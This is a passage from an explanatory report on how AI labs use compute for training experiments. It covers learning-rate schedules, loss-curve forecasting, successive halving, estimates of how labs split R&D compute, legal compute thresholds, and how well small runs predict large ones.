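A branch can also test some changes to the architecture, if the modified model starts out computing the same thing as the old one. *Multi-Head Attention Residuals* (2026) describes adding new connections between layers to an existing model with 8 billion parameters. The modified model and an unmodified control started from almost identical losses and trained on the same 10 billion tokens in the same order. Scores on GSM8K, a set of mathematics word problems, rose from 19 to 47, but comparison with the control showed that only 3.2 points of the gain came from the new connections. Even with a control, a branch measures the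 effect of adding a change late, which may differ from the effect of training with it from the start.

### Why a run stopped early is not a short run

A run stopped after 10% of its tokens has the same N′ and D′, and therefore the same f, as a run of the same model planned for that length. The stopped run usually has a higher loss because its learning rate hasn't yet come down, as with Kaplan's long schedule.

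Most large language models have used a cosine schedule. After the warm-up, the learning rate follows half a cosine wave from its peak down to, usually, 10% of the peak. A fraction x of the way through the run, the rate is:

learning rate = peak × [0.55 + 0.45 × cos(πx)]

At x = 0.1 this gives 98% of the peak, and at x = 0.5 it gives 55%. A short run that had finished its own schedule would be at 10%.

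A high learning rate keeps the loss higher than the model's progress would suggest. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* describes one explanation, which treats the loss as the height of a landscape of possible parameter settings, with a river at the bottom of a valley. The large steps of a high learning rate carry the model quickly downstream but also bounce it between the valley's sides, and its height above the river adds to the loss. When the learning rate falls, the model settles towards the river and the loss drops quickly.

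Comparing training runs before the learning rate has been lowered can make equally good recipes look different. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) compares four variants of a model trained with different learning rates. Those with higher rates had worse losses during the main part of training. But when the researchers took a checkpoint of each after 300 billion tokens and lowered the rate to zero over another 50 billion, the losses were equivalent.

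### A constant rate and a short cooldown

The usual remedy is to keep the learning rate constant after the warm-up and lower it only in a short final phase, the cooldown. Zhai and colleagues suggested this for image models in 2022, and Hu and colleagues used it for language models in early 2024 under the name warmup-stable-decay. *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations* (Hägele, Bakouch and colleagues, 2024) then tested it systematically against the cosine schedule.

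They trained a 210-million-parameter model on both schedules, tuned the peak learning rate for each, and got almost the same final loss with a cooldown over the last 20% of updates. In a run of 200,000 updates, a 5% cooldown was nearly enough to match the other schedule. The two schedules also performed about equally on benchmarks for a 1-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens. They tested an 8-billion-parameter model only in a short run, and noted that keeping the learning rate high for a long time can make large runs unstable.

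Since the learning rate stays constant until the cooldown, researchers can start a cooldown from any checkpoint while the main run continues. In the 10^25 FLOP example, they could take the checkpoint at 1.5 trillion tokens and cool it down over the next 167 billion. This would show how good the model would have been if they had planned to stop at 1.67 trillion tokens. The cooldown takes 1% of the full run's compute, while a separate run of 1.67 trillion tokens would take 10%.

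The method also reduces the compute needed to fit scaling laws, because one long run can replace several shorter ones. Suppose researchers want the final loss of a model at 10, 15, 20 and 25 tokens per parameter. With cosine schedules they need four runs, which process 70 tokens per parameter in total. With a constant learning rate they can train once to 25 and add cooldowns for the other three lengths. If each cooldown is 10% of the length, the three add 1, 1.5 and 2 tokens per parameter. The total is then 29.5, which takes 42% as much compute as the four cosine runs. Hägele and colleagues applied the same reasoning to all the models in the Chinchilla study and estimated that the study could have taken 2.36 × 10^23 FLOP instead of 5.59 × 10^23.

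A cooldown is not always necessary, since Porian and colleagues recovered the Chinchilla result without one. But Hägele and colleagues note that the losses in that work were still too high, so a cooldown matters most when researchers need to know how good the finished model would be.

### Predicting the rest of the curve

Another way to use an unfinished run is to predict where its loss will end up. The Chinchilla formula isn't suitable for this, because its constants come from runs that completed their schedules. Luo, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Power Law for Loss Curve Prediction Across Learning Rate Schedules*, replaced the number of updates with S, the sum of the learning rates of all updates so far:

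loss = L₀ + A × S^(−α) − (reduction from lowering the rate)

Here A is a fitted constant, not algorithmic efficiency. The first two terms describe training at a constant rate. The last term grows with each cut in the learning rate, and its effect builds up over the following updates.

The group fitted the formula to three runs of at most 24,000 updates and used it to predict runs with other schedules, some of them three times as long. For models with 25 to 400 million parameters, the average error was 0.004 to 0.005, about a tenth of the gap between AdamW and Muon in the experiment by Zhao, Wertheimer and colleagues. In a separate test, the formula predicted the final loss of a 128,000-update run with less than a third of the error of a Chinchilla-style fit, using about a fifth of the compute.

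Bergsma and colleagues at Cerebras used small models to learn the shape of the loss curve. They built on *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks* (Qiu and colleagues, 2025), which found that loss curves from models of different sizes overlap almost exactly after rescaling. The Cerebras team only had to divide each curve by its final loss, provided the models had the same learning-rate schedule, ratio of tokens to parameters, and AdamW timescale. The timescale is roughly the share of the run over which the optimiser averages its updates, and it depends on the learning rate, the weight decay and the number of updates.

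One way to predict a large run's final loss is to train it partway and find the value that best aligns its loss curve with the small models' curve. When this method was used to choose the weight decay for a 1.7-billion-parameter model, 30% of the run was enough to pick a setting almost as good as the best. For a 3.3-billion-parameter model, 10% was enough. Picking the setting with the lowest loss so far also worked early in the larger model's runs, but it failed for the smaller model.

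Even a good formula can predict poorly when it is fitted only to the early part of a curve. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) fitted curves for a 4-billion-parameter model up to 120 billion tokens and extended them to 200 billion. The predictions were close for three learning rates but poor for the fourth, which was much too low. At that rate, the model improved so slowly that its curve had not begun to flatten by 120 billion tokens, so the fit predicted a steep fall that didn't happen.

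Warm-up length is another difficult case, because a longer warm-up raises the early loss but can lower the final one. *Balancing Early Performance Sacrifices with Long-Term Gains* (2026) fitted a formula to the first 50,000 or 75,000 updates of three runs at each of three peak learning rates. The formula was good enough for choosing the warm-up length in runs of up to a million updates. At the highest peak learning rate, the chosen warm-up gave a final loss of 3.303, compared with 3.322 for a short fixed warm-up.

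Other methods use information beyond the curve. Zhang, Wen and Ma (2026), in *Configuration-to-Performance Scaling Law with Neural Ansatz*, fine-tuned a small language model on the settings and results of 3,225 public training runs. The model predicts a run's final loss from its settings alone, before the run starts. Its errors were 20–40% lower than those of the Chinchilla formula, including for runs with up to ten times as much compute as any it was trained on. But Zhang and colleagues expect it to fail on a completely new architecture or dataset, which is often what a researcher with a new idea is testing.

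Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, found evidence of this weakness. They retrained the same predictor and tested it on 682 public runs, mostly of language models. They measured skill as the share of error a forecast removes compared with assuming the loss stays at its last value. The predictor's skill was 0.79 when it had seen other runs from the same set of experiments, but only 0.28 when it hadn't.

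General-purpose language models did better. Given the settings, a description, the code and the first 20% of each pretraining run, Claude Opus 5 had a skill of 0.70, compared with 0.66 for the best program that used only the curve. Zhao, Li and colleagues trained 72 small models, half of them with a code change that froze the embeddings after the 20% mark and so had no visible effect before then. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol read a description of the change and correctly predicted which run would end with the lower loss in all 36 pairs. Choosing the run with the lower loss at the 20% mark was right only 46% of the time.

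### Dropping weak candidates

Researchers with many candidates can save compute by stopping the weakest early. The standard method is successive halving, in which they train all the candidates for a while, stop the worse half, and repeat with the rest until one remains. In *Non-stochastic Best Arm Identification and Hyperparameter Optimization* (2015), Jamieson and Talwalkar adapted this method for choosing training settings.

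Suppose a laboratory has 16 candidate recipes and tests each with the 10^23 FLOP run from the first table. Training all 16 to the end would take 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP and cost about $2.6 million. With successive halving, the laboratory can give every surviving candidate the same amount of extra training at each stage, or it can give every stage the same total compute, as Jamieson and Talwalkar do. The table measures compute in complete candidate runs and includes a last stage in which the winner finishes its run.

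| Candidates | Progress, equal training per candidate | Compute | Progress, equal compute per stage | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 20% | 3.2 | 3% | 0.52 |
| 8 | 40% | 1.6 | 10% | 0.52 |
| 4 | 60% | 0.8 | 23% | 0.52 |
| 2 | 80% | 0.4 | 48% | 0.52 |
| 1 | 100% | 0.2 | 100% | 0.52 |
| Total | | 6.2 | | 2.6 |

The total is about $1 million with equal training per candidate and $410,000 with equal compute per stage. The cheaper plan drops eight recipes after only 3% of their training, when the learning rate is still close to its peak. Zhao, Li and colleagues tested a simpler rule, which trains all the candidates to 20% and then finishes only the most promising one. With 16 candidates, this takes 0.2 × 16 + 0.8 = 4 units of compute and costs $640,000.

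*Faynt* (2026), a paper on models that play the video game Super Smash Bros. Melee, describes a search that used the first of these plans. The researchers started with 16 recipes for a 75-million-parameter model and narrowed them to 8, 4, 2 and finally 1, with the same amount of extra training at each stage. The winning recipe's learning rate for Muon was half the value carried over from earlier experiments.

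Successive halving works only if the early ranking is right. Jamieson and Talwalkar show that a comparison between two candidates is certain to be right once each candidate's loss is less than half the gap between their final losses away from its own final value. If two recipes will end at 2.80 and 2.84, the guarantee requires each loss to be within 0.02 of its final value. That is a strict condition for language models, whose loss often falls by more than this during the cooldown. The condition isn't necessary, though, since two loss curves that fall in parallel keep their order throughout.

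The best number of candidates also depends on how soon their differences appear. Li, Jamieson and colleagues (2016) point out in *Hyperband* that a fixed budget can train many candidates briefly or a few for longer. Their method, also called Hyperband, runs successive halving several times with different numbers of candidates, so researchers don't have to guess the best number.

Comparing candidates of different sizes causes a more predictable error. At the same compute, a small model has trained on more tokens than a large one and often has a lower loss at first, even if the large one would end up better. Plain halving therefore tends to keep small models. *Active Budget Allocation for Efficient Scaling Law Estimation via Surrogate-Guided Pruning* (Schram, Hiller and colleagues, 2026) corrected for this by ranking models on their predicted future losses. This gave accurate scaling laws with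 up to 98.7% less compute than training every model fully.

However, predicting learning curves isn't always worth the compute. *Successive Halving with Learning Curve Prediction via Latent Kronecker Gaussian Processes* (2025) tested a predictor that needed some complete curves to learn from. For all three architectures tested, results were better when the same compute was spent on training candidates longer before each cut and ranking them by current performance.

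Zhao, Li and colleagues got better results from forecasts that needed no extra training runs. They replayed ten sets of pretraining experiments, 85 runs in total, and in each set continued only the run that GPT-5.6 Sol predicted would end best. On average, the gap between that run's final loss and the best was at most 1% of the range of final losses in the set. To do as well by continuing the runs with the lowest loss so far, they had to continue a quarter of the runs in one group of experiments and half in the other. Compared with that method, the forecasts reduced the training budget by 34% in the first group and 43% in the second. The forecasts gave no advantage in experiments on fine-tuning or reinforcement learning.

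### Experiments that are not partial runs

The fraction f is a poor guide to the compute needed for research that doesn't involve pretraining a model. An evaluation, for example, takes only forward passes through a finished model. Running the 100-billion-parameter model on 10,000 questions, with 5,000 tokens each, takes 10^19 FLOP, a millionth of its training compute. Research on inference methods, which are ways to get better answers from the same model, also runs a finished model but can use many more tokens. If the model makes 1,000 attempts at each question, the total rises to 10^22 FLOP. In both cases the compute depends on the size of the model and the amount of text it processes, not on how long it trained.

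Data generation also requires a finished model. Generating 10 billion tokens of training text with the 100-billion-parameter model takes 2 × 10^21 FLOP. Testing the text in a branch of the same model takes another 6 × 10^21 FLOP, and f counts only the compute for the test. Researchers could generate the text with a smaller model, but then they would be testing different data.

Reinforcement learning is hard to scale down because the starting model must be good enough to solve some of the problems. A model with 1 billion parameters may fail at all of them and learn nothing, even if a larger model would have improved quickly. A researcher can instead start from a strong model and train it for less time, but the early results are less informative than in pretraining. In the tests by Zhao, Li and colleagues, Claude Opus 5's skill fell to 0.43 on reinforcement learning runs, and the best curve-fitting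 program in the main comparison scored only 0.13. Rewards fluctuate so much that assuming no further change is a fairly good forecast.

Partial runs can also miss failures that appear only late in training. Zhao, Li and colleagues compared 100 runs that failed with 200 similar runs that didn't. When they allowed one false alarm for every five healthy runs, the best general-purpose monitor caught 41% of the failures in advance. A simple threshold did better, but it relied on the same measurement used to label many of the runs as failures.

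Bergsma and colleagues had such a failure while training a Celerity model with 1.8 billion parameters. The loss began to rise visibly only after 90% of the run. They compared the curve with a smaller model's and saw that the problem had started at around 60%, just after they had restarted the job on a different allocation of hardware. They then trained with different batch sizes and traced the fault to a numerical error in the code that computed the loss, which occurred only when the hardware processed the data in batches of certain sizes.

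## How much of a laboratory's compute goes to experiments

AI companies seldom disclose how they divide their compute between experiments and the models they release. Outsiders know roughly how much three of them spent on compute for research and development (R&D): OpenAI and two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their compute spending when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Denain and Wu estimated how much of that spending went to final runs. They define a final run as all the training, including post-training, that produced a released model.

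| Company | Period | R&D compute spending | Share for final runs | Other R&D compute per dollar of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $9.40 |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $3.40 |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $7.10 |

The companies spent the rest of the money on experiments, synthetic data, and models that they trained but never released. The table therefore gives an upper limit on what they spent on experiments.

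### Where the estimates come from

The total for OpenAI comes from press reports about documents the company showed investors in September 2024, so the last quarter is a projection. According to Epoch AI, the reports listed $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research compute, with the research cost spread over "multiple years" in the accounts. Epoch assumed two years, so it put actual research spending at $2 billion. If OpenAI spread the cost over three years, the total would be $6 billion and the share for final runs would fall to 8%.

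Press reports of this kind can be fairly accurate. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) cites a report that Anthropic spent $6.8 billion on cloud compute in 2025. Anthropic's later prospectus puts the figure at $7.3 billion, according to a *Wall Street Journal* article quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

GPT-4.5 accounts for most of the estimated cost of OpenAI's final runs. Epoch had better evidence about the model's hardware than about its parameters or tokens, so Epoch multiplied the number of GPUs by the running time and the hourly price. It assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per GPU-hour. The geometric means of these ranges give about $390 million, out of roughly $480 million for all final runs. For the other models, Epoch estimated the number of operations and converted it into dollars. GPT-4o, at 1 to 5 × 10^25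 FLOP, would have cost about $36 million at 35% MFU and $2 per GPU-hour.

Companies pay to train a model months before they release it, so Denain and Wu compare each period's spending with the models released in a period that starts and ends one quarter later. OpenAI probably trained GPT-4.5 between May and September 2024 but released it in February 2025, so comparing 2024 spending with 2024 releases would leave it out and reduce the share for final runs to about 2%.

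The lag also matters because spending grows quickly. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that OpenAI's spending grows about threefold a year. At that rate, an error of one quarter in the lag would typically change the ratio by about 30%.

For the two Chinese companies, the totals are more certain than the estimates for final runs. Across Denain and Wu's ranges for MFU and the price of a GPU-hour, the highest cost is 4.7 times the lowest. In each of their 50,000 simulations, they used one MFU and one price for all of a company's models, because they expected both values to depend mostly on the market and the period. An error in either value therefore shifts the estimates for all of that company's models in the same direction and does not average out.

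MiniMax's higher share depends heavily on Hailuo 02, a video model. MiniMax published too little about it to estimate its training cost precisely. Denain and Wu's 90% interval for that cost runs from $5 million to $51 million, or 4% to 36% of MiniMax's R&D compute spending. Without the Hailuo models, the share for final runs falls to 12.2%, with a 90% interval of 6.4% to 23.5%. That figure is too low because the R&D total still includes whatever MiniMax spent on developing Hailuo. Z.ai's share may be too high because its reported spending covers only compute services bought from other companies and omits hardware that Z.ai owns.

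The intervals are too wide for the differences between the companies to mean much. Denain and Wu consider the evidence inconclusive on whether companies behind the frontier need fewer experiments because they can copy what has worked elsewhere. MiniMax fits that pattern, but Z.ai doesn't. In a separate article, Epoch AI argues from the same data that copying does not remove the need for experiments. This conclusion is safer because it requires only that final runs take up a minority of the spending, which is true of all three companies, even at the upper end of the interval for MiniMax without Hailuo.

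### Shares of spending and shares of operations

A company that spends 10% of its R&D compute budget on final runs probably performs more than 10% of its R&D computing operations in them. Engineers tune a final run carefully and keep the chips busy for weeks. Experiments leave chips idle more often, while researchers fix bugs, restart failed jobs or decide what to try next.

If all R&D compute costs the same per GPU-hour, but work outside final runs has half the MFU of final runs, then final runs would account for about 18% of R&D operations at OpenAI, 37% at MiniMax and 22% at Z.ai. Nobody has published the ratio of MFUs, and it may be changing as final runs include more reinforcement learning.

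### What the remaining budget could buy

Suppose a laboratory uses 10% of its annual R&D compute budget on a single final run. The other 90% is nine times as much compute, enough for 900 experiments that each use 1% of the final run's compute. If the experiments have half the MFU of the final run, the number falls to 450. At two runs per comparison, that is 225 comparisons a year, or nearly one per working day.

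At the spending ratios in the table, and with equal MFU, the budgets outside final runs would buy about 940 such experiments at OpenAI, 710 at Z.ai and 340 at MiniMax, if each cost 1% of the company's combined spending on final runs. If each cost 1% of GPT-4.5's final run alone, OpenAI could have afforded about 1,160.

No laboratory would spend the whole amount on experiments of one size. The same nine final runs' worth of compute could also pay for this mixture:

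| Type of run | Compute per run, relative to the final run | Number of runs | Total, in final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-size models that are never released | 100% | 3 | 3 |
| Large tests | 10% | 20 | 2 |
| Near-frontier experiments | 1% | 200 | 2 |
| Small experiments | 0.01% | 20,000 | 2 |

The mixture is invented, but it shows that spending shares are a poor guide to the number of experiments. Two laboratories with the same budget and the same final run could differ widely, with one running 200 near-frontier experiments and the other 900. Compute used to generate data or test finished models would reduce either number.

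The number of 1% experiments a laboratory can run depends on the ratio of its R&D budget to its final run. If both double, it can still run 900. The number rises only if the budget grows faster than the final run.

### Other disclosures of development costs

DeepSeek's figure of $5.576 million for DeepSeek-V3 excludes earlier research and ablation experiments (tests that remove or change one component at a time). If final runs took the same share of R&D compute at DeepSeek as at the three companies above, the total would have cost between $25 million and $58 million. This range is only an illustration, since DeepSeek has not published the total and may have needed more or fewer experiments than the others.

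In 2025, Jacob Morrison and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI and several universities estimated the environmental impact of creating a series of language models with up to 13 billion active parameters. Development, including experiments and failed runs, had about half the impact of the final training runs. If impact is roughly proportional to compute, final runs took about two thirds of the compute, a far larger share than at OpenAI, MiniMax or Z.ai.

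The difference may come partly from what each estimate includes. The institute's estimate covers the development of one series of models, while the companies' totals cover all their R&D compute, including research for products that may never be released. The institute also released many small models and counted their training as final runs. A company that trained the same small models only to test a recipe would count them as experiments.

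### Anthropic's filing

A company must publish detailed accounts before it sells shares to the public in the United States. Anthropic published its accounts in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated October 26. The amounts below are from Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, which took the first two rows from the filing and estimated the other two.

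| Use of compute | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All compute and infrastructure | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |
| Serving customers, at most | $1.02 billion (44%) | $2.38 billion (27%) |
| Free access to Claude, at most | $0.12 billion (5%) | $0.64 billion (7%) |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion (52%) | $5.93 billion (66%) |

The last row combines final runs, experiments and Anthropic's own use of Claude. Anthropic describes its compute as a single resource shared by all workloads and does not disclose the split. Internal use of Claude includes some research, such as writing code for experiments, but presumably also ordinary office work. The percentages for OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai are therefore a poor basis for splitting Anthropic's $5.93 billion.

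Anthropic published a narrower breakdown in September. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed compute allocation as one of three measures that the public could follow. Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) reports that safety work used 6% of Anthropic's AI R&D compute in one week of July 2026. Anthropic pointed out that safety research usually needs less compute than training large models, so the figure is weak evidence of how many safety experiments the company ran.

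OpenAI's division of compute has moved the other way. R&D made up about 74% of its compute spending in 2024, but Epoch AI estimates that the spending was split about evenly between R&D and serving users in 2025. Compute spending on R&D still grew, from about $5 billion to about $8 billion, because OpenAI's cloud spending rose from $6.8 billion to $16.3 billion.

Experiments compete with customers for the same chips. Anthropic says in its filing that demand consistently exceeds its available compute. In the first half of 2026, it earned $16.29 billion in revenue, or about $6.80 for each dollar it spent on serving customers. At that average rate, an experiment that uses $160,000 of compute would displace about $1.1 million of revenue. The real loss is probably smaller, because the customers a company turns away may be worth less than the average one. But an experiment still costs a company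 that is short of compute more than the rental price of the chips.

### Whether legal thresholds count experiments

Laws that use compute thresholds generally count the operations that went into one model, but not the experiments that helped its developer design it. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, which brings extra obligations, if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP in total. The Act's explanatory text includes pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning in that total. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines treat a model's life as starting with its large pretraining run, which comes after any smaller experimental runs.

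The guidelines also use 10^23 FLOP as a rough minimum for calling a model general-purpose. Some experiments are that large. In the earlier example of a 10^25 FLOP final run, a test with a tenth of the parameters and a tenth of the tokens takes 10^23 FLOP. But the Act's definition excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, so a model trained only for such a test would not count as general-purpose under the Act.

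California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including the original training run and later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications. A separate small run adds nothing to the final model's total. A branch from a checkpoint, however, modifies an existing model. If the checkpoint had already taken more than 10^26 operations, a literal reading would make the branch a frontier model, even if the experiment added very little compute.

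A laboratory can thus spend ten times as much compute on experiments without bringing its final model any closer to either threshold. This makes sense if the purpose is to identify capable models, since compute used to train a discarded test model does not directly make the released one more capable. But it also makes the thresholds a poor measure of how much research a laboratory is doing.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes audited reports on how a company uses all its compute. The company would log the GPU-hours, code and data for every R&D job, and an outside auditor would check the totals. The public report would combine experiments, data generation and the training of more capable models in one category, capabilities R&D, but the auditor could use the logs to separate final runs from experiments.

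## How well small runs predict large ones

Most of a laboratory's experiments are far smaller than its final run, so they are useful only if their results carry over to it. Researchers use them to predict a larger run's loss, which of two methods will do better in it, and how the finished model will perform on tasks. Accuracy in one of these predictions doesn't guarantee accuracy in another. For one model described below, a forecast of the loss was off by 0.2%, but an ordinary forecast of its mathematics test score was about half the true value.

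### The loss of a larger run

OpenAI made a well-known loss forecast for GPT-4. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), a run of that size is too large for extensive tuning, so the company wanted a training set-up whose results it could predict from smaller runs. It trained models by the same method with as little as a ten-thousandth of the compute, and fitted this curve:

loss = a × C^b + c

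Here C is training compute, b is negative, and c is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute. OpenAI made the forecast shortly after the main run started, without using any results from that run, and the curve predicted the final loss accurately. Outsiders can't repeat the forecast because OpenAI never disclosed GPT-4's training compute.

Marin, a project that develops language models in the open, trained a series of models called Delphi with a single recipe and recorded its forecast of the largest model's loss in advance. That model has 25 billion parameters and trained on 628 billion tokens, which took about 10^23 FLOP. Marin's *About Delphi* reports that the forecast, based on runs about 300 times smaller, came within 0.2% of the final loss.

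That error is also small when measured in compute. Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* that a 2% change in loss can correspond to a 40% change in compute. At the same ratio, a 0.2% change in loss corresponds to about a 4% change in compute.

A forecast's accuracy depends heavily on how the forecaster fits the curve. *Meta Models* (2026) compares several forecasts for the seven largest Delphi runs, which range from 10^21 to 10^23 FLOP. Marin's forecast was off by 0.018 on average. The Chinchilla formula, fitted to 81 smaller Delphi runs, was off by 0.149, about three times the gap between AdamW and Muon in the experiment by Zhao, Wertheimer and colleagues.

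A formula can fit small runs closely and still predict large ones badly. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) used the usual procedure to fit the Chinchilla formula to four published sets of runs, including Delphi's. For each set, they looked for other constants that matched the data at least as well, then extended the most optimistic and most pessimistic curves to 300 times the compute of the largest run. The compute needed to reach a given loss differed between the two curves by a factor of 14 to 146. These curves are extremes, and part of the gap arises because the usual procedure stops short of the best fit. But in an artificial example, two fits within 1% of the best possible fit still differed by a factor of about 75.

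Much of the difficulty in predicting large runs comes from estimating the constant for the loss that would remain with unlimited resources. Small runs give little information about it because their loss is still falling steeply. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, fitted the formula to separate samples of runs with 4 to 34 million parameters. The fitted curves agreed near those sizes but diverged at larger ones.

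Whether two fitted curves are made to level off at the same value can decide which method appears better. Lourie and colleagues compared transformers that normalise vectors before each main step of a layer (pre-norm) with transformers that do so afterwards (post-norm). Pre-norm did better over the sizes they trained, which went up to 134 million parameters. When they let each curve level off at its own value, post-norm appeared to overtake pre-norm at some larger size, but pre-norm stayed ahead when both curves had to level off at the same value. They recommend pre-norm, partly because post-norm was harder to tune at every size. Pre-norm is also today's usual practice.

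### Choosing between datasets

A researcher choosing between two methods only needs to predict which will do better, not exactly how well each will do. Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) tested in *DataDecide* how often results from small models correctly identify the better of two datasets. They trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, on each of 25 datasets, with 100 tokens per parameter. They counted a dataset as better if the 1-billion-parameter model trained on it had a higher average score across ten multiple-choice tests and three runs with different random seeds.

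Comparing models with 150 million parameters identified the better dataset for the large model in about 80% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Each small model took about 2% of the large model's compute. With 25 datasets there are 300 pairs, so about 60 choices were wrong, presumably mostly between datasets of similar quality. For the same compute, none of the eight methods tested for fitting a curve to several model sizes and extending it was more accurate than a comparison at one size.

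Training settings can also lead researchers to choose the wrong dataset. Researchers usually train on every candidate dataset with the same settings to keep the comparison fair, but the best settings depend on the data. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a 125-million-parameter model separately on a public dataset and on a version with more duplicates removed. The model did better with the original at one learning rate, but better with the version with fewer duplicates at a slightly higher rate. Developers tune a large model's learning rate to the data they have chosen, so a comparison at one arbitrary rate can favour the wrong dataset.

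Wang and colleagues explain the reversal with an approximation for a single update:

change in test loss ≈ −η × alignment + (η²/2) × curvature

Here η is the learning rate. Alignment measures how far a step that lowers the loss on the training data also lowers it on the test text, and curvature measures how much of that gain a large step loses by overshooting. At a tiny learning rate, alignment alone determines how two datasets rank, but at ordinary rates curvature can reverse their order.

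One proposal is to train the small models at a tiny learning rate. At a common rate of 3 × 10^−4, the ranking of 23 datasets from a 125-million-parameter model was very different from the ranking from a tuned 1-billion-parameter model. At 10^−5, the correlation between the two rankings rose above 0.95, where 1 is perfect agreement. A model trained this slowly learns little, so the method can rank datasets but can't predict how much the better one will help.

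Some choices depend on model size in a way that small runs don't reveal. *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026) looked for the best number of times to repeat a dataset. That number rose between 35 and 50 million parameters, reaching 16, and extrapolating that trend gave about 24 repeats at 80 million. But the best value tested at 80 million was 8. At 520 million parameters, 8 repeats beat 16 in all 12 paired runs.

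### Choosing between optimisers

Wen and colleagues' comparison of AdamW with ten other optimisers shows how much tuning a fair test requires. For each optimiser, at six combinations of model size and data, they changed one setting at a time, kept any change that lowered the loss by more than 0.003, and continued until no change met that threshold. For six more combinations, they retuned only the settings whose best values had shifted with scale. A full search for every optimiser at 1.2 billion parameters would have taken too much compute, so they fitted a formula to the best settings from those twelve cases and extended it to that size. They checked the formula with a full search for AdamW, and the settings it predicted gave a loss within 0.003 of the best.

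Wen and colleagues trained models with 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters at one to eight times the Chinchilla ratio. The advantage over AdamW shrank from about 1.4 times to 1.1 times as the models grew. They then fitted curves to 16 runs and predicted that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters and the Chinchilla ratio.

Later runs make that prediction doubtful. Khona and colleagues trained a mixture-of-experts model with 72 billion parameters, 8 billion of them active, on a trillion tokens. Muon reached a lower loss than AdamW, even with batches twice as large, and avoided AdamW's sudden jumps in loss. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026), the sequel to the original study, again reports an advantage of about 10% for plain Muon at 1.2 billion parameters. But a variant that keeps the overall size of each weight matrix fixed had an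 advantage of 20–30%, which grew with longer training. At 8 billion parameters and about 20 tokens per parameter, this variant's final loss was 0.04 lower than AdamW's, although the researchers chose the settings for both optimizers by hand.

The advantage may have shrunk because the settings suited the larger models less well. When Qiu and colleagues scaled the learning rate and weight decay with model size according to theory, Muon and two related optimisers, SOAP and Shampoo, kept an advantage of about 1.4 times from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. With incorrect scaling, the advantage quickly disappeared. Wen and colleagues reported their full check at 1.2 billion parameters only for AdamW, so it doesn't rule out this explanation for Muon.

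### Carrying settings from small models to large ones

Those scaling rules are based on the maximal update parametrisation, or μP, which Yang and colleagues introduced in 2021. With μP, developers can find a good learning rate on a narrow model (one with short vectors) and convert it for a wide model, where a search would take too much compute.

In a matrix product, each output is a sum with one term per input entry. An update by Adam changes every weight by roughly the learning rate. These changes line up with the input, so their effects add up instead of cancelling out, and doubling the width doubles the change in the output. To keep that change the same, the developer has to halve the learning rate:

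learning rate for Adam ∝ 1 / width

The rule scales the learning rate as 1/width, so if 0.004 works best at a width of 1,024, it gives 0.0005 at a width of 8,192. The random weights at the start of training partly cancel out, so their combined effect grows only with the square root of the width, and their typical size should shrink as 1/√width. Muon adjusts the update to a matrix as a whole and follows a different rule, under which the learning rate for a square matrix stays the same at every width.

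The derivation assumes very wide models, and at realistic widths the best learning rate can still drift. *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer* (2025) finds such a drift for Muon, but this raises the loss only slightly because the loss is almost flat around the best rate. The derivation also holds the number of updates constant as the width grows, so a longer run needs a separate rule. Delphi's recipe multiplies the learning rate by (2.5 billion / tokens)^0.3, which is about a fifth for the largest model. μP doesn't determine the exponent of 0.3, and a run on many more tokens could need a different one.

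Larger models are less sensitive to their settings. Lourie and colleagues tried random settings and counted how many came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss. The share rose from 7.9% at 4 million parameters to 28.1% at 134 million, so small models need the most careful tuning. The group got an accurate scaling law only when it tried 256 combinations of settings per size, and could not see a reliable one with 4 or 16. Running so many combinations on small models is practical because, with data in proportion to model size, one run with 1 billion parameters takes as much compute as about 65,000 runs with 4 million.

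Small models can also reproduce some of the failures of large ones. In attention, the scores between tokens can keep growing until each token draws almost entirely on one other token, and the loss then rises sharply. Large models can fail this way at ordinary learning rates. Wortsman and colleagues showed in 2023 that small models fail the same way at much higher learning rates, and that rescaling the vectors before computing the scores fixes the problem in both. Delphi's models use this fix. A researcher can therefore test a fix without risking a large run, but only for a known type of failure. Raising the learning rate would not have exposed the numerical error in the Celerity run, because that error depended on how the hardware divided the batches.

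### Noise between random seeds

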